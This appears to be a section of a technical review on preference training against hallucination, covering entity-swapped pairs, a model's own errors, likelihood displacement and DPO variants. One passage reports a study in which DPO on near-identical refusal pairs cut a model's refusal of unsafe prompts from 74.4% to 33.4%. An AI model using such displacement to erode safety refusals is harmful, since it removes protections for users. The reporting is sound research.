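The clearest success with text is in translation. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, started with ALMA-7B-R, a model already tuned heavily for translation. They had it translate millions of English news sentences into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese, and an automatic detector flagged translations whose meaning was far from the source. The model then produced 40 new translations of each flagged sentence, and a second program picked the one closest in meaning to the source. If that translation passed the detector, it became the chosen response and the hallucinated translation became the rejected one, so both normally came from the model.

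Training on these pairs reduced the average hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005%. A general measure of translation quality fell from 81.8 to 80.8, but adding the model's earlier preference data brought it back to 81.6 without raising the hallucination rate. In French, Italian and Spanish, which weren't in the new training data, the hallucination rate fell from 0.273% to 0.030%.

The wrong translations contributed a good deal. On the development data, SFT on the corrected translations alone only reduced the hallucination rate to 0.078%, while the full loss, which adds a preference term to the supervised one, reduced it to 0.005%. The preference term alone gave 3.556%, almost entirely because the Russian output collapsed, with hallucinations rising from 186 to 83,836. In each of the other four languages, the preference term alone did better than SFT.

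But these errors are very different from naming the wrong university. Depending on the language, 58% to 86% of them were translations that repeated the same phrase over and over. A program that swaps entities would never produce such loops, so the model's own output can provide negatives here that swapping can't. The study is weaker evidence about which negatives would best correct a fluent sentence with a wrong name, and it doesn't compare the model's errors with edited ones.

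The same detector selected the training pairs and measured the result. To check whether this mattered, Tang and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold so that it also counted milder errors. At the lowest threshold, the rate of detected errors fell from 1.067% to 0.271%, a 75% reduction, compared with 96% at the original threshold. The improvement is real, but it is greatest for the gross errors the detector finds most easily.

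### Having the model write its own false sentences

A compromise is to edit the text but have the model being trained write the errors. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with APASI, a method described in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*. The image model first describes each picture, and a program records which objects the model tends to mention together. If a description mentions a desk and a keyboard, for example, the program might choose a computer mouse, which the description doesn't mention. The program then has the model write a sentence about the mouse without seeing the picture, and replaces one of the original sentences with it.

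Each step imitates a known type of error in models that describe images. These models tend to add objects that usually appear with the ones in the picture, and to rely on language instead of the picture. They also make more mistakes towards the end of a description, so the program replaces later sentences more often. By default, it replaces a fifth of the sentences.

After training on 23,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated an object in 38.1% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, down from 51.0%. Three rounds of training, with fewer replaced sentences each round, lowered the rate to 31.7%, and a single round on 130,000 pairs lowered it to 23.2%.

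APASI needs no labels, because it assumes only that the altered description contains more errors than the original. The original, the chosen description in DPO training, may therefore contain errors too. Errors before the replaced sentence do no harm, because that text is the same in both descriptions and cancels in the DPO loss. But if the original version of the replaced sentence contains an error, training favours that sentence, error included.

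The method also shares two problems with entity swaps. The program checks that the new object isn't in the description, but not that it isn't in the picture, so some of the sentences meant to be false may be true. The inserted sentences also begin with a fixed template such as "A mouse appears", which the model could learn as a shortcut unless the original descriptions use the phrase equally often.

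The comparison with edited errors from another model is inconclusive. In Lu and colleagues' table, POVID, which trains on errors written by GPT-4V, reached 33.6%, better than the basic version of APASI, even though POVID's errors are less natural for LLaVA. But POVID's results vary widely between papers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* reports 50.7% from a retest on the same benchmark, compared with 55.7% for the untrained model, while Yu and colleagues report 36.7%. Differences this large for a single method make any ranking across papers unreliable, including the rankings that supporters of on-policy data cite.

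To apply the APASI idea to text, one could ask the model where Muto studied without showing it the article, and use a wrong answer as the replacement name. That answer would more likely be Waseda than Vitesse Arnhem. This resembles MaskEnt, in which BART fills a gap without seeing the article, except that the guess comes from the model that will be trained on the pair.

### Realistic errors in the wrong places

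If edited negatives fail only because they are unrealistic, a good enough imitation of the model's errors should work. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles step by step.

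A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four injected errors. Each error was followed by an admission of the mistake and then the correct step. The loss excluded the wrong steps, so the models learned to notice and repair errors without learning to make them.

Wu and colleagues based the multiplication errors on mistakes that fine-tuned models made, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To compare the two, they took 100 solutions in which a model had made a mistake and drew 10,000 injected errors for each incorrect step. The draws included the model's exact wrong step in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

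Even so, accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points. On Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third. The models had learned to recognise injected errors but often missed natural ones. The table shows this for three of the six combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
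| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognising an error wasn't always enough to fix it. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the injected errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the wrong step.

This is a serious problem for the idea that realistic content makes a negative useful. The injected errors looked like the models' own, but the program placed them at random, while a model's errors occur where its calculation goes wrong. The equivalent for entity swaps would be replacing Keio with Waseda for a model that already knows where Muto studied. Waseda is a realistic error, but this model wouldn't have made it there. A dataset builder could first ask the model each question and make swaps only for those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

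Another explanation of the results is less favourable to on-policy data. If the program injects an error into a step that the model can do, the model can spot it by redoing the step, but if the model made the error itself, redoing the step will often produce the same wrong answer. Natural errors may therefore be harder to recognise whatever the training data contains. Wu and colleagues didn't train any model on its own errors, so they cannot tell whether that would have worked better. Multiplication is also the only task for which they measured how well the imitated errors matched natural ones, so the largest fall in the table, on Sudoku, might partly reflect a poorer match.

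This also isn't a test of preference training, because the models learned to repair an error after writing it, whereas DPO on a swapped pair aims to make the error less likely. A negative that doesn't help a model learn to repair errors could still help it avoid them.

### What it costs to find mistakes

Supporters of editing mainly reply that someone has to find the model's own mistakes. For German, Tang and colleagues had the model translate about 10 million sentences and got 671 pairs, or about one for every 15,000 translations. Across all five languages, 27 million translations produced 16,612 pairs. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of time and computing power.

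The other drawback of using the model's own mistakes is that they have to be labeled. Of the translations the detector flagged, native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones. When Tang and colleagues lowered the threshold for the training data, they got more pairs but worse results, with a hallucination rate of 0.018% instead of 0.005%.

The same problem appears in work on images. Yu and colleagues sample five descriptions for each prompt. They normally discard the prompt if all five contain errors, because even the best one would be wrong, or if none do. Keeping these prompts nearly doubled the training data, but the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a set of questions about images, rose from 34% to 65%, slightly worse than the untrained model's 61%. Ranking a model's answers is therefore not enough to build good pairs, since the chosen answer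 also has to be correct.

Wrong names are especially hard to label because the name is plausible and the sentence around it is fluent. Suppose a model names the wrong university in 40% of its answers, and a judge catches 70% of these errors and never rejects a correct answer. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 60 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, so one in six accepted answers is false. Any of these that become chosen responses will teach the model the error. The errors the judge misses will also tend to be the most convincing ones, which training most needs to remove.

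Editing avoids this problem because it starts from verified answers. A list of such answers would also make it easy to label the model's own mistakes by comparing names. On-policy negatives are easiest to label for questions with short, known answers and hardest for long answers about obscure subjects, where no list exists and a judge has to check every claim.

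## Whether the wrong answer belongs in the training loss

The DPO loss makes both edited errors and a model's own errors less probable. On the third view, this penalty adds little, because most of the improvement comes from making the correct answer more probable. When the right and wrong answers are nearly identical, making the wrong one less probable can also make the right one less probable.

### How much the correct side contributes

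*What Matters in Data for DPO?* provides the broadest evidence for the third view, though it covers general instructions rather than factual errors. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with DPO on different pairings of them. On UltraFeedback, the larger of the two datasets, the AlpacaEval score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whenever the best answer was the chosen response, whichever answer was rejected. Improving the chosen response while always rejecting the worst answer raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

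The contrast is weaker on TruthfulQA, which is closer to this report's subject. Scores ranged from 58.6 to 62.2 when the rejected answer was changed, and from 56.1 to 62.2 when the chosen answer was changed. SFT on the best answers alone raised the score from 46.8 to 57.1, about two-thirds of the gain from the best DPO run, which used the worst available answers as the rejected ones. An entity swap creates the opposite kind of pair, because the wrong answer differs from the right one only in a name.

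The paper also proves that DPO is nearly the same as SFT if the chosen answers are fixed, the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training, and $\beta$ is small. The main reason is that the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a model's own samples, is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

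The pushes against the samples therefore cancel, leaving the push towards the chosen answers. In the matching experiment, this form of DPO scored 58.0 on TruthfulQA, and SFT scored 57.1.

But the pushes cancel only if the samples are unfiltered. If a judge keeps only the wrong answers, the sum over them equals the gradient of the model's total probability of error, so pushing against them reduces errors. The proof therefore doesn't apply to on-policy methods that select mistakes. It doesn't apply to entity swaps either, because it assumes that the two responses are independent, and a swap is a copy of the correct answer with an entity replaced.

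### The DPO loss for a one-name swap

Let the chosen response consist of an opening $p$, the right name $a$ and an ending $u$. The rejected response has the same opening and ending but the wrong name $b$. Write $s(v \mid c)$ for the shift in the log-probability of text $v$ after context $c$ since training began. The shared opening cancels, which leaves the margin

$$m = \beta\,[\,s(a \mid x,p) - s(b \mid x,p)\,] + \beta\,[\,s(u \mid x,p,a) - s(u \mid x,p,b)\,]$$

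The first bracket compares the two names in the same context, which is the purpose of the swap. The second compares the same words after different names, which can have odd effects. Suppose the model gives the next word a probability of 0.9 after "Keio" and 0.6 after "Waseda". The loss raises the word's score after "Keio" in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and lowers it after "Waseda" in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, both changes act on mostly the same parameters, so the decrease outweighs the increase and the word becomes less probable after either name.

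Repeated names cause another problem. In the Muto pair, the second sentence calls him "the Keio graduate" in one version and "the Waseda graduate" in the other. After a first sentence in which he attended Waseda, repeating "Waseda" is the consistent continuation, but the loss penalises it.

Suppose the response ends with the name and each name is one token, so only the first bracket remains. Before training, the model gives the right name a probability of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.05. After training, it gives them 0.20 and 0.01, so the ratio between them rises from 6 to 20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is $0.1 \times \log(20/6)$, or about 0.12, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.635.

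Training has worked by this measure, but the right answer is now less likely. The combined probability of the two names has fallen by 0.14, which has gone to continuations that appear in neither response. If all of those continuations are wrong, the chance of an error has risen from 70% to 80%.

### Why the right name can become less probable

This couldn't happen if training adjusted each name's score separately. Raising Keio's score and lowering Waseda's would always make Keio more probable, as in the earlier example with Vitesse Arnhem. But a language model computes every token's score from the same hidden vector $h$, which summarises the context. The score of token $z$ is $W_z \cdot h$, where $W_z$ is that token's vector. A DPO update moves $h$ in the direction $W_a - W_b$, which changes every token's score in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_a - W_b)$.

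Two-dimensional vectors are enough to reproduce the worked example. Let Keio be $(3, 1)$ and Waseda $(3, -1)$, where the first number represents what the two universities have in common, and let a single token with the vector $(0, 2)$ stand for all other continuations. The difference between the names is $(0, 2)$, so the scores of Keio, Waseda and the other token change in proportion to 2, −2 and 4. A step of size 0.3 changes their probabilities from 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 to 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79. The first number cancels out of the update, although it represents most of what makes either name a sensible answer. The update therefore raises the score of any token that, like Keio and unlike Waseda, has a positive second number.

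Razin, Malladi and colleagues coined the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and gave this explanation for it. They showed the effect by running DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They call this displacement catastrophic. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was benign because variants such as "yes" gained. For the Muto question, a shift from "Keio University" to "Keio Gijuku" would be benign, while a shift to a third university would be catastrophic.

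For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with what they call the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score predicts more displacement. If a swap changes only the last token, the model predicts every token of both responses from the same vectors, so $S_w$ equals $S_l$ and the score is zero. Zero is the highest possible score when the two sums have equal norm. A swap that changes only one name is therefore close to the worst case by this measure, although pairs with a much longer rejected response can score higher.

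Razin and colleagues also found harm in a more realistic setting, where they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. They sampled pairs of answers from the model, and in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. That remedy is of little use for entity swaps, because the method deliberately makes the two answers similar.

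Pal and colleagues (2024), who introduced DPO-Positive with their Smaug models, had already connected DPO's failures to small edits. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) summarises their observation as a drop in accuracy on pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues dispute that edit distance predicts displacement. When they grouped UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the chosen responses became more probable in almost every group, whereas the CHES ranking matched the amount of displacement exactly. But UltraFeedback pairs are separately written answers, and even the closest probably differ by much more than a name, so the result doesn't show that one-name edits are safe.

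### What later work adds

Later work mostly confirms that the problem exists but doesn't settle how much it matters for facts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute the problem to similarity between responses, though each measures similarity differently. It links the harm in mathematics and reasoning to the small number of correct responses. A question about where someone studied also has few correct answers, so if the right name loses probability, there are few other correct answers to gain it.

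Which answer gains probability may depend on which one the model already ranks highest. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes work by Ren and Sutherland, who found that the push against rejected responses dominates DPO's gradient and concentrates probability on the token that is already most likely. This helps if the model already ranks Keio highest. If it ranks Waseda highest and the swap used Kyoto University, training could strengthen the Waseda error instead of removing it.

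Some reports of displacement use a looser definition. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that describe images, reports that the chosen response's reward under DPO rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while the rejected response's reward fell to −25. These rewards are the shifts $s(y)$ multiplied by $\beta$, so +2 means the chosen response was still more probable than before training. Razin and colleagues' definition compares the start of training with the end, so this decline doesn't count as displacement under it.

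*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises movement away from the reference model only for responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best model under that objective gives every response in the dataset at most $1/e$ of its original probability. A right name that starts at 0.30 would end at about 0.11 or lower. The usual objective leads to the same loss without this limit, so the loss permits a large fall in probability, but training won't necessarily produce one.

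### Losses that protect the right name

The simplest remedy adds the supervised loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

In the worked example, the fall from 0.30 to 0.20 adds 0.405 to the supervised term and subtracts 0.058 from the DPO term, so any $\alpha$ above about 0.14 gives that outcome a higher loss than no training. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking DPO* that the result is sensitive to $\alpha$. The upward push on the chosen response has weight $\beta\sigma(-m) + \alpha$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, the DPO part of this weight starts at 0.05 and then shrinks, while the supervised part stays at 1. The remedy is then mostly SFT with a weak push against the wrong answer, which is close to what proponents of the third view recommend.

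*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* includes a supervised term in its loss and finds that displacement largely disappears, but it has no run without the term for comparison. Razin and colleagues trained with and without the term and found that it stopped refusals from falling, though filtering out similar pairs raised refusals more.

DPO-Positive leaves the loss alone until the chosen response drops below its starting probability, then subtracts a penalty from the margin:

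$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \beta\lambda \max(0, -s(y_w))\big)$$

With $\lambda$ at 5, the fall to 0.20 now raises the loss, so the penalty discourages displacement. But it doesn't set a lower limit on the right name's probability because, as Cho and colleagues point out, the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the probability of the wrong response towards zero. In the example, once the wrong name's probability is below about 0.4%, the loss is again lower than at the start, even with the right name at 0.20.

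Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, does provide a floor. In the DPO loss, it replaces the rejected response's current probability with the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the wrong response's original probability, so pushing that response towards zero brings only a limited reward. For a single pair, as long as training never raises the loss, the chosen response keeps at least the same fraction of its own original probability:

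$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the proof shows that the right name's probability can't fall below 0.15, but it covers only one pair at a time. In a dataset of thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the probabilities of some right answers drop below their lower bounds.

Pipano and colleagues replace the fixed $\beta$ with one that grows as a response becomes less probable. Their loss, SquaredPO, is

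$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(y_w)\, s(y_w) - \beta(y_l)\, s(y_l)\big), \qquad \beta(y) = \beta\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The table shows each loss for the worked example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, $\alpha$ at 1 and the values of $\lambda$ used above. In both outcomes, the probability of the wrong name falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

| Loss | Before training | Right name falls to 0.20 | Right name stays at 0.30 |
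|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.635 | 0.616 |
| DPO with supervised term | 1.897 | 2.244 | 1.820 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.735 | 0.616 |
| Bounded-DPO | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| SquaredPO | 0.693 | 0.389 | 0.370 |

Every loss is lower when the right name keeps its probability, but DPO, Bounded-DPO and SquaredPO also reward outcomes where it falls. SquaredPO rewards them most, because the multiplier for the wrong name rises fivefold while the one for the right name rises by half. It offers protection by stopping early. If the right name's probability doesn't change, the margin reaches 5 when the wrong name is at about 6% of its original probability. DPO would have to reduce the wrong name's probability by a factor of $e^{50}$ to reach the same margin, which leaves far more room for other answers to be disturbed. Pipano and colleagues report less displacement than with DPO when training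 Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, but that task has many acceptable answers, unlike a question about a name.

New losses in general also have a poor record. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Training only on the edited words

Another approach is to keep the first bracket of the swap margin and drop the second:

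$$m_{\text{edit}} = \beta\,[\,s(a \mid x,p) - s(b \mid x,p)\,]$$

Masking removes the odd effects on later words, and also those on repeated names if only the first mention counts toward the loss. Mask-DPO applies a similar idea to whole sentences. But masking doesn't prevent displacement at the name itself, which occurred in the worked example with only the bracketed term present.

It is also possible to drop the wrong name from the loss and use the error only to find where the correction belongs. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, do this for instructions about how a model should reason, such as to think in Chinese. Qwen3-32B writes a response, and an editor finds the first place where it breaks the instruction and supplies a replacement, on average less than two tokens long. The model continues from the corrected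 text, and the editor intervenes again if needed. The loss for each correction is

$$\ell = -\log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid s)$$

where $s$ is everything up to the error and $y^\star$ is the replacement.

The edit-based version raised the share of responses that followed the instruction from 13% to 87%, while SFT on every token of the same corrected responses reached only 40.3%. The edit-based version also had a penalty that kept the model close to the original between corrections, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole difference. Its accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems fell from 61% to 57%.

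For the Muto question, the equivalent is to let the model write "Muto graduated from" and, when it produces "Waseda", train only on "Keio" at that point. This is as precise as an edit and corrects the model where it fails. It is unknown whether this works for facts, since following an instruction requires no new knowledge. Yakovleva and colleagues also formulate a DPO version that would train against the replaced tokens, but leave the comparison to future work.

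### SFT, ORPO and DPO on the same pairs

The code experiment by Erfanian and colleagues is the most direct test of the third view so far. They trained the same models with three losses on identical pairs. The experiment swapped identifiers in code, such as method names, rather than people, places or dates.

The task is to fill a gap in a program given the code before and after it. For about 400,000 gaps in public code, three strong models wrote wrong completions with four kinds of error: an invented method name, an argument the function doesn't accept, an undefined variable, and an import of a package or symbol that doesn't exist. Erfanian and colleagues then selected about 100,000 pairs, balanced across eight programming languages and the four kinds of error. The main test, Delulu, has 1,950 gaps and covers the same four kinds.

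The table gives exact-match scores as percentages. In the rows marked "cut", the scorer shortened each output to the number of lines in the reference. HumanEval-Infilling and SAFIM test gap-filling in general.

| Model and test | Untrained | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Delulu | 42.9 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 24.2 |
| 7B, Delulu, cut | 48.8 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 25.8 |
| 3B, Delulu | 45.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 13.3 |
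| 3B, Delulu, cut | 52.0 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 16.9 |
| 7B, HumanEval-Infilling, single lines | 40.2 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 8.5 |
| 7B, SAFIM, calls to libraries | 53.9 | 72.6 | 71.0 | 38.1 |
| 7B, SAFIM, blocks of code | 12.4 | 26.3 | 25.7 | 19.6 |
| 3B, HumanEval-Infilling, multiple lines | 27.1 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| 3B, HumanEval-Infilling, random spans | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.2 | 47.2 |

SFT raised exact match on Delulu by 18.8 points at 7B, but this gain isn't evidence that the negatives help, because the main SFT run's training data included no wrong completions. Erfanian and colleagues credit SFT's success partly to selection for difficulty, but their main run didn't use the fool rate to select difficult examples.

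The ORPO loss does include the negatives, and ORPO scored 0.7 points higher than SFT at 7B and 1.0 higher at 3B. On 1,950 gaps, 0.7 points is about 14 completions, which could easily be chance. ORPO did slightly worse than SFT on the two SAFIM tests in the table.

The study lacks an SFT control trained on the same number of ordinary gaps from the same code, for which nobody had written a wrong completion. If that control also scored about 62%, generating errors would have contributed nothing to the SFT result. ORPO needs a similar control that keeps the correct completions but replaces the hard negatives with unrelated wrong code. Without it, even a reliable advantage over SFT wouldn't show that plausible errors work better as negatives than arbitrary ones.

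### What changed with the training data

Erfanian and colleagues also varied the amount of data, the kinds of error and the programming languages. All of these runs used SFT on the 7B model, and the table shows their exact-match scores on Delulu.

| Training data | Examples | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.9 |
| All errors and languages | 5,000 | 18.7 |
| All errors and languages | 20,000 | 26.9 |
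| All errors and languages | 50,000 | 61.7 |
| All errors and languages | 100,000 | 61.7 |
| Invented methods only | 32,000 | 57.3 |
| Invalid arguments only | 32,000 | 57.0 |
| Undefined variables only | 32,000 | 57.1 |
| False imports only | 32,000 | 25.5 |
| Python only | 16,000 | 7.8 |
| Five languages without Python | 16,000 | 31.9 |
| All eight languages | 16,000 | 31.1 |

Training on invented methods, invalid arguments or undefined variables gave almost the same score. The three runs should have scored about the same even without transfer, because they used only the correct completions and so trained on much the same data. For all three kinds of error, the gap is the original one and the correct completion is the original code. The kind of error changes only the rejected completion, which SFT ignores. Erfanian and colleagues instead interpret the similar scores as evidence of transfer,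 through a shared lesson about not inventing identifiers.

Imports differ because the generator chose an import line and the program moved the gap there. A model trained only on such gaps learned to write import lines, and its score on SAFIM's library calls fell to 15.8%. Imports are also the only case where generating the wrong answers affected the correct ones, because it determined which lines were hidden.

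The small-data runs are harder to explain. Training on 5,000 or 20,000 correct completions left the 7B model well below its untrained score, and so did all three runs that varied the language. A lack of data should limit the improvement, not cause a 24-point loss. The 3B model rose from 45.9% to 53.2% with 20,000 examples, so a dataset of that size and kind isn't harmful in itself. Something about how the 7B model was trained seems to have caused the losses.

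Training on Python alone reduced exact match on the Python part of Delulu from 25.4% to 1.9%, and training on five other languages instead reduced it to 20.6%. Erfanian and colleagues describe the second result as transfer between languages, but that training still made the model's Python worse. The full run is better evidence of transfer. Its training data contained no C++ or TypeScript, yet exact match rose from 27.2% to 67.2% in C++ and from 32.1% to 43.3% in TypeScript.

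The full dataset also helped other 7B models. StarCoder2 rose from 43.9% to 59.3% and CodeLlama from 23.6% to 58.7%, although just cutting the untrained CodeLlama's output to length raised its score to 46.2%. These results strongly support training on correct completions in the right format, but none of them depends on including incorrect completions.

### DPO or its settings?

Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse to outputs that run past the end of the gap. DPO might not teach a model to stop because both completions end in the same place. The tokens that mark the end therefore contribute to the swap margin only through the second bracket, where their effects largely cancel. SFT and ORPO train the model directly on the ending.

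Over-long output can't account for most of the damage. Cutting the 7B model's completions to the right number of lines raised exact match only from 24.2% to 25.8%, so the remaining lines were usually wrong too. Displacement would explain this, because the correct identifier would lose probability to others that appear in neither completion. Some of the lines that exact match counts as wrong could be equally good code, but edit similarity, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.62 after cutting, compared with 0.77 for the untrained model. Erfanian and colleagues don't report the probability of the correct completions during training, which would show whether displacement occurred.

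The training settings are just as plausible a cause. The published configuration omits $\beta$ and the reference model, and lists one learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which may suit SFT better than DPO. Four DPO and ORPO runs finished, one for each method and model size, so no search for better settings was completed. The batch size is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 32, which is four examples per GPU times eight accumulation steps. If each of the eight GPUs processed different examples, as is usual, the batch size was actually 256, and DPO made about 390 updates instead of 3,100.

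DPO also worked in some cases. The 3B model trained with it had the best score of the four on random spans, 47.2%, and the 7B model trained with it beat the untrained model on blocks of code. In work on images, Peng and colleagues used DPO with great success on pairs of sentences from the model itself. The loss therefore doesn't always cause the collapse, though near-identical pairs may make it more likely.

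Tang and colleagues saw a similar failure in translation when they trained with a preference term alone. Their model's Russian output collapsed, and adding a supervised term prevented this. ORPO includes such a term and DPO doesn't, so its absence could explain much of the 38-point gap in the code experiment. A good first test would be to run DPO on the same pairs with a supervised term, or to start it from the SFT model. If DPO then only matched SFT, the third view would hold for code completion, and the wrong completions would be unnecessary.

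## What training on swapped entities does to stored knowledge

If the prompt doesn't include the article, the effect of training on a swapped pair depends on whether the model has already stored the relevant fact, which it may not have. A model completing code can often work out the right method name from the surrounding lines, but it can't work out where Muto studied from a prompt without the article.

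### Known, outranked and unknown facts

A model may store the fact that Muto went to Keio and rank Keio first, store it but rank another answer higher, or not store it. In this example, training on the Keio–Waseda pair raises Keio's score by 1 and lowers Waseda's by 1. The table gives invented probabilities for each case before training, and Keio's probability afterward.

| What the model knows | Keio, before | Waseda, before | Keio, after |
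|---|---|---|---|
| Knows Keio and prefers it | 90% | 4% | 97% |
| Knows Keio but prefers Waseda | 30% | 60% | 72% |
| Doesn't know | 2% | 2% | 5% |

The pair helps most when the model knows the correct answer but prefers another. Yet with $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60 in every row, so DPO trains just as strongly on pairs that provide little benefit. If the model already prefers Keio, further training on the pair mainly adds a risk of likelihood displacement.

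If the model doesn't know the answer, it can lower the loss by memorising that the footballer Muto went to Keio University, which doesn't help it answer any other question. It can also learn a general habit of guessing, such as naming a famous Tokyo university for any Japanese footballer.

The choice of loss should affect how strongly a swapped pair encourages guessing. SFT raises the probability of the whole sentence, including the opening "Muto graduated from", which commits the model to naming a university. In DPO, the terms for the pair's shared opening cancel, so the loss doesn't directly reward answering over admitting ignorance. ORPO does reward answering, as does the supervised term added to DPO to protect against displacement. This argument rests only on the formulas, because the main experiments on the problem used SFT.

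### Fine-tuning on new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on 6,142 factual questions with correct answers. They kept the number of questions fixed and varied how many the model could already answer.

To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and recorded its top answer and 16 random samples for each set. A fact is HighlyKnown if the top answer is always right and MaybeKnown if it is sometimes right. It is WeaklyKnown if the top answer is never right but some of the random samples are, and Unknown if all 170 answers are wrong. Among the training questions about where someone was educated, 54% were Unknown and only 3% HighlyKnown, so university swaps would often involve facts that this model didn't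 know.

The sampling test can classify a lucky guess as knowledge. A model that picks at random among ten Tokyo universities will output Keio in some samples, so the fact will count as WeaklyKnown.

The table shows accuracy on held-out questions after training on facts from one category. "Early" is the point of best accuracy on a separate development set, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and "late" is after 50 passes.

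| Training facts | All questions, early | All questions, late | HighlyKnown questions, early | HighlyKnown questions, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on Unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. It learned Unknown facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. According to a regression across mixtures of known and unknown facts, learning a full dataset of known facts would add 7.3 points to accuracy, and learning a full dataset of unknown facts would subtract 8.3.

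MaybeKnown facts made the best training data. Long training on WeaklyKnown facts, for which the model's top answer is always wrong, damaged facts that the model had known well. A pair therefore seems most useful when the model sometimes answers Keio and sometimes Waseda, and riskier when it hardly ever answers Keio.

Every answer in this training data was correct, as is the chosen response in a swapped pair. A pair about a fact the model doesn't know could therefore do harm even if the loss never included the wrong name.

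### Guessing and overwriting

One explanation is that the model learns to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model which can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions can still learn what such answers look like. It then gives all unfamiliar questions the same distribution of answers, which they call a blind guess:

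$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the training target for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In one run, the target for unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. In a second run, the targets were split equally among all four letters, and the predictions moved towards an even four-way split.

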